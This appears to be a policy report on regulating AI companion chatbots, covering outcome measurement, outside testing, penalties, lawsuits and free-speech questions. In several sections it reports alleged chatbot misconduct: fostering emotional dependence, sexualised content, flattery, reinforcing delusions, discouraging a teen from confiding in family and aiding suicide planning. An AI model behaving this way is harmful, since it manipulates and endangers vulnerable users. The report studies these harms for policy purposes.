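The most important figure is how many more users got much worse than in a comparison group. An operator can create this group without withholding help from anyone. When it introduces a new crisis protocol, it can use the protocol with a random half of its users and keep the rest on the existing, lawful one for the first three months. It then asks both groups the same few questions about sleep, mood and contact with other people.

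Suppose 5% of users get much worse over three months with the old protocol, and the operator hopes the new one will cut this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the operator would need about 6,700 answers from each group. If only one person in five replies, it would have to survey about 34,000 people in each group. Large operators can easily do this. Smaller ones could pool their results through a regulator or a university.

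Operators could manipulate this measure too. An operator could make its users appear healthier by closing the accounts of people who seemed unwell, so the results must include everyone who started in each group. The people doing worst may also be the least likely to answer, which is a reason to report how many people in each group stopped replying. The operator should file its questions and its definition of "much worse" with the regulator before the test begins, so that it can't later choose the definition that makes its product look best.

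The price is some loss of privacy, so the operator should ask for consent even though fewer people will then take part.

### Testing from outside

Outsiders can test a product without the operator's cooperation. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI in partnership with BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations. The testers posed as vulnerable users in various situations and looked for harmful replies, designs that encourage dependence, and problems with consumer rights and data protection.

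The three apps failed in different ways. Replika had strong guardrails but encouraged dependence. When a tester asked it to be his girlfriend, it replied that it had thought about asking him the same thing. Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. My AI limited its features for young people but still raised concerns. A regulator that checked only for forbidden content would have missed Replika's main problem.

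Tests like these show what an app can do to someone who behaves as the tester did, but not how often it happens to real users or whether it harms them. Short tests also miss how a user's relationship with the app develops. The results go out of date quickly. A test of Character.AI from before it closed open-ended chat to minors would be of little use for judging what a 15-year-old can use there now.

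Regulators could improve on the method by repeating each scenario many times, recording the date and version, and keeping some accounts active for months. They could also run the same conversation twice, changing only the user's age or state of mind, to see whether the app treats vulnerable people differently.

Outside tests are fast. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and by October the watchdog group Common Sense Media had reported that some of the product's protections didn't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Under Adam's Law, the first audit of an existing chatbot could come more than two years later.

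### Who brings the case

New York leaves enforcement of S9051B to its attorney general. One successful case can change a product for all its users in the state, and nobody has to show that a particular child suffered. The New York State Senate's text also requires a website for complaints and voids any contract in which users give up their protection. But an attorney general has limited staff and many other priorities, so a small companion app may never attract attention.

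Families can sue without waiting for an official to act. Under SB 243, anyone who suffers an injury from a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law is harder to use because a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. Private lawsuits can also reveal a company's internal documents, but the company's lawyers will read the child's conversations.

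Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. In China they can summon a company's legal representative, order the company to fix a problem and suspend new registrations. App stores there must refuse or remove services that haven't completed their assessments, though a store can check only that an assessment exists, not whether its contents are true. Removing an app takes effect quickly and needs no trial, but it is a crude remedy because it also cuts off users who were doing well.

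### What 1,000 violations would cost

Suppose an operator has annual revenue of $100 million and commits 1,000 violations, each affecting a different child. The table shows the most it could have to pay, except for SB 243, where damages have no upper limit.

| Rule | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | 1,000 × $25,000 | $25 million |
| California, Adam's Law | 1,000 × $5,000 if negligent, or × $15,000 if intentional | $5 million or $15 million |
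| California, SB 243 | 1,000 × $1,000 | At least $1 million, if every child sues and wins |
| China | One fine of RMB 200,000 | About $30,000 |
| UK | 10% of $100 million | $10 million under consumer law; £18 million under the Online Safety Act |
| EU, AI Act | 7% of $100 million | $7 million for a small or medium-sized company; otherwise €35 million |

The fixed sums in the last two rows matter at this size. The Online Safety Act allows a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, though many private chatbots fall outside that Act. For breaches of its bans, the AI Act allows a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. The limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower figure for smaller ones.

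China's highest fine of $30,000 is trivial for this operator, which earns that much in less than three hours. The fine also applies only when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. An order to stop providing the service is a more serious threat.

The EU's maximum penalty overtakes New York's for larger companies. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum rises to $700 million, while New York's maximum for the same 1,000 violations is still $25 million, or 0.25% of revenue. New York's maximum could be much higher, however, because S9051B doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If a chatbot flattered each of the 1,000 children 100 times and every reply counted, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. New York's 2025 AI companion law instead allows up to $15,000 per day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion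 Laws*.

A penalty deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to get caught. Suppose an unlawful feature earns $8 million, and the operator thinks it has a one in five chance of paying $25 million and giving up the profit. Its expected loss is $6.6 million, so the feature is worth keeping. If the chance of getting caught rises to one in three, the expected loss is $11 million, and keeping the feature would lose money on average. Spending on outside tests that raise the chance of getting caught can therefore deter as much as a higher fine.

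New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If the company's main asset is a model, losing it could cost more than the fine.

### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida that October. She alleged that he had fallen in love with a chatbot and that the app lacked proper safeguards to keep teenagers out of sexual and suicidal conversations. The companies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech and let most of the case go ahead.

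Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle the case in January 2026, before it reached a jury, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). A settlement spares a family years of litigation, but it leaves other companies and parents without a ruling on what a safe product would have done.

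California named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies causing his death and has argued that he broke its terms of use, that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

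If that last figure is right, it is strong evidence against judging a safeguard by counting referrals, because under SB 243 the operator could report more than 100 referrals for a boy who died.

No court seems to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable for his death, and more families have sued since. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group representing plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says conversations with ChatGPT led the boy to believe that someone with his good character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026)). If his account is right, a detector that looked only for explicit talk of suicide could have missed much of the danger. The case also shows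 an advantage of private lawsuits over state laws such as Adam's Law and New York's S9051B, which protect users in their own states. A family in Lebanon can at least try to sue an American company where it is based.

OpenAI has also argued, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Courts will have to be careful, because a company has a reason to stop checking for danger if it becomes liable when its software detects some, and little reason to check in the first place if it is never liable for what it misses.

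### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents.

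The suits rely on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading customers. This helps the states because they can argue that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. But a company that promises less is harder to sue under this law. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models, which goes well beyond protecting vulnerable users.

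OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI's best factual argument may be timing, since all the incidents could predate the teen version it released in August. That would matter more for an order to change the product than for penalties over past conduct.

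The courts do not appear to have ruled on these suits yet. Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September. The eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, are a much smaller group than the 42 who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta over its social networks. Nearly every state settled with Meta in August 2026 for $18 billion and stronger safety measures for children, which suggests that patient litigation can work. However, the litigation took about three years, long enough for a 13-year-old user to turn 16.

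### Enforcement in Europe

The clearest European case so far was brought under data protection law. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did too little to check users' ages.

An operator could correct all of those faults and still make lonely people feel guilty for logging off. No authority seems to have fined a companion app under the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation. BEUC's study attributes this to the bans' uncertain definitions and their requirement of significant harm, which, according to the study, often leaves out psychological harm. The European Commission's guidelines count psychological harm, so the greater obstacle may be proving how severe the harm was and what caused it. The study recommends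 stronger rules for group lawsuits and an EU liability regime that makes proof easier for victims.

### Free speech

Opponents of these laws argue that they regulate speech by restricting what a chatbot may tell users, and that users have a right to read a reply even if no person wrote it. This argument seems strongest against New York's ban on output framed as the chatbot's opinion. The state would have to explain why a 17-year-old may read a columnist's opinion of her school's dress code but not a chatbot's.

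Supporters answer that the laws regulate how a company designs a product for children. Their case is strongest when the output deceives someone, as when a chatbot claims to be human, or when the rule covers notifications rather than what the chatbot says. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, recommends targeting design features instead of content. That should help in court, although flattery is arguably both a design feature and content.

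The courts have settled little of this. Judge Conway's ruling came early in a case that ended without a trial. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision helps states that want such checks for sexual role play, but it is much less relevant to a homework assistant. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a companion chatbot statute.

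### Whether federal law should override the states

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies have a fair argument for it, because the same assistant may fall inside California's definition of a companion and outside Idaho's, and an operator that serves the whole country has to follow both laws. Even governors accept that Congress could do more than they can, according to Levy. The opposing argument is that Congress has passed no comparable protections, so overriding the state laws now would leave many users unprotected.

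President Trump has warned the states not to regulate AI, and a White House executive order discourages burdensome state AI laws. The order can't repeal state laws, but the Justice Department can challenge them in court. JCOTS reports that the order exempts child safety protections, and that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. A state that wanted to protect vulnerable adults from manipulation, such as a grieving 78-year-old, would therefore run a greater legal risk than one that protected minors.

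Two bills in Congress show what a federal law might contain. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would also help adults by letting people sue over AI systems as defective products. Neither bill appears to have become law, and in late October 2026 Levy said Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

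### The burden on small operators

A $300,000 audit would cost a company with $100 million in annual revenue 0.3% of that revenue, and a company with $2 million 15%. Small companies could leave the market, which would give users fewer alternatives to the biggest AI companies. Adam's Law therefore exempts operators with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032, including the operator in the penalty example.

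But a small company can have very attached users. Most companies that sell only companions probably earn less than $500 million, so California will audit the large general assistants while many romance apps go unaudited for years. Revenue is also a poor guide to how many people a product could harm, since a free app might have five million users and hardly any income. A threshold based on the number of users, like China's, would work better. California could still keep the cost down by giving small operators a standard set of tests and sending its own testers to the apps with the most complaints.

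The exemption covers audits only. A small operator that admits children still has to assess risks, set the protective defaults and answer for violations.

### Review the law after it takes effect

Virginia has not yet passed a chatbot law. Its legislature sent two bills from its 2026 session to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study, and the commission recommended introducing legislation again. The commission acknowledged that little evidence shows particular design features cause harm across the population, and that the proposed remedies are untested. But it concluded from the history of social media that waiting for scientific evidence would take too long, that companies' voluntary promises had mostly failed, and that a lack of public data had delayed action. One of its six principles is that legislators should review a law's effects once it is in force.

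A legislature can more easily justify acting on weak evidence if a review clause commits it to correcting its mistakes. New York's memory limit is a good candidate for review because nobody can settle by argument whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

Critics of a review clause object that companies dislike uncertain rules and that lobbyists get a second chance to weaken them. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it would carry the greatest risk, since protections could lapse during a budget dispute. A better clause would keep the law in force but require an independent body to publish its findings by a fixed date and the legislature to vote on its recommendations. The clause should list the measures in advance, including how many users got much worse, how many moved to unregulated products, and how many adults lost features because of a failed age check.

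California won't have its first round of audits until 2029, so a review in 2028 would have to rely on other evidence. Nine state laws take effect on staggered dates during 2027, so some of that evidence could come from comparing users in states where a law has begun with similar users in states where it hasn't. The comparison would be imperfect because operators may change their products for the whole country at once. It also requires measurements from before the laws begin, and New York's S9051B takes effect on 1 January 2027, less than four weeks away.
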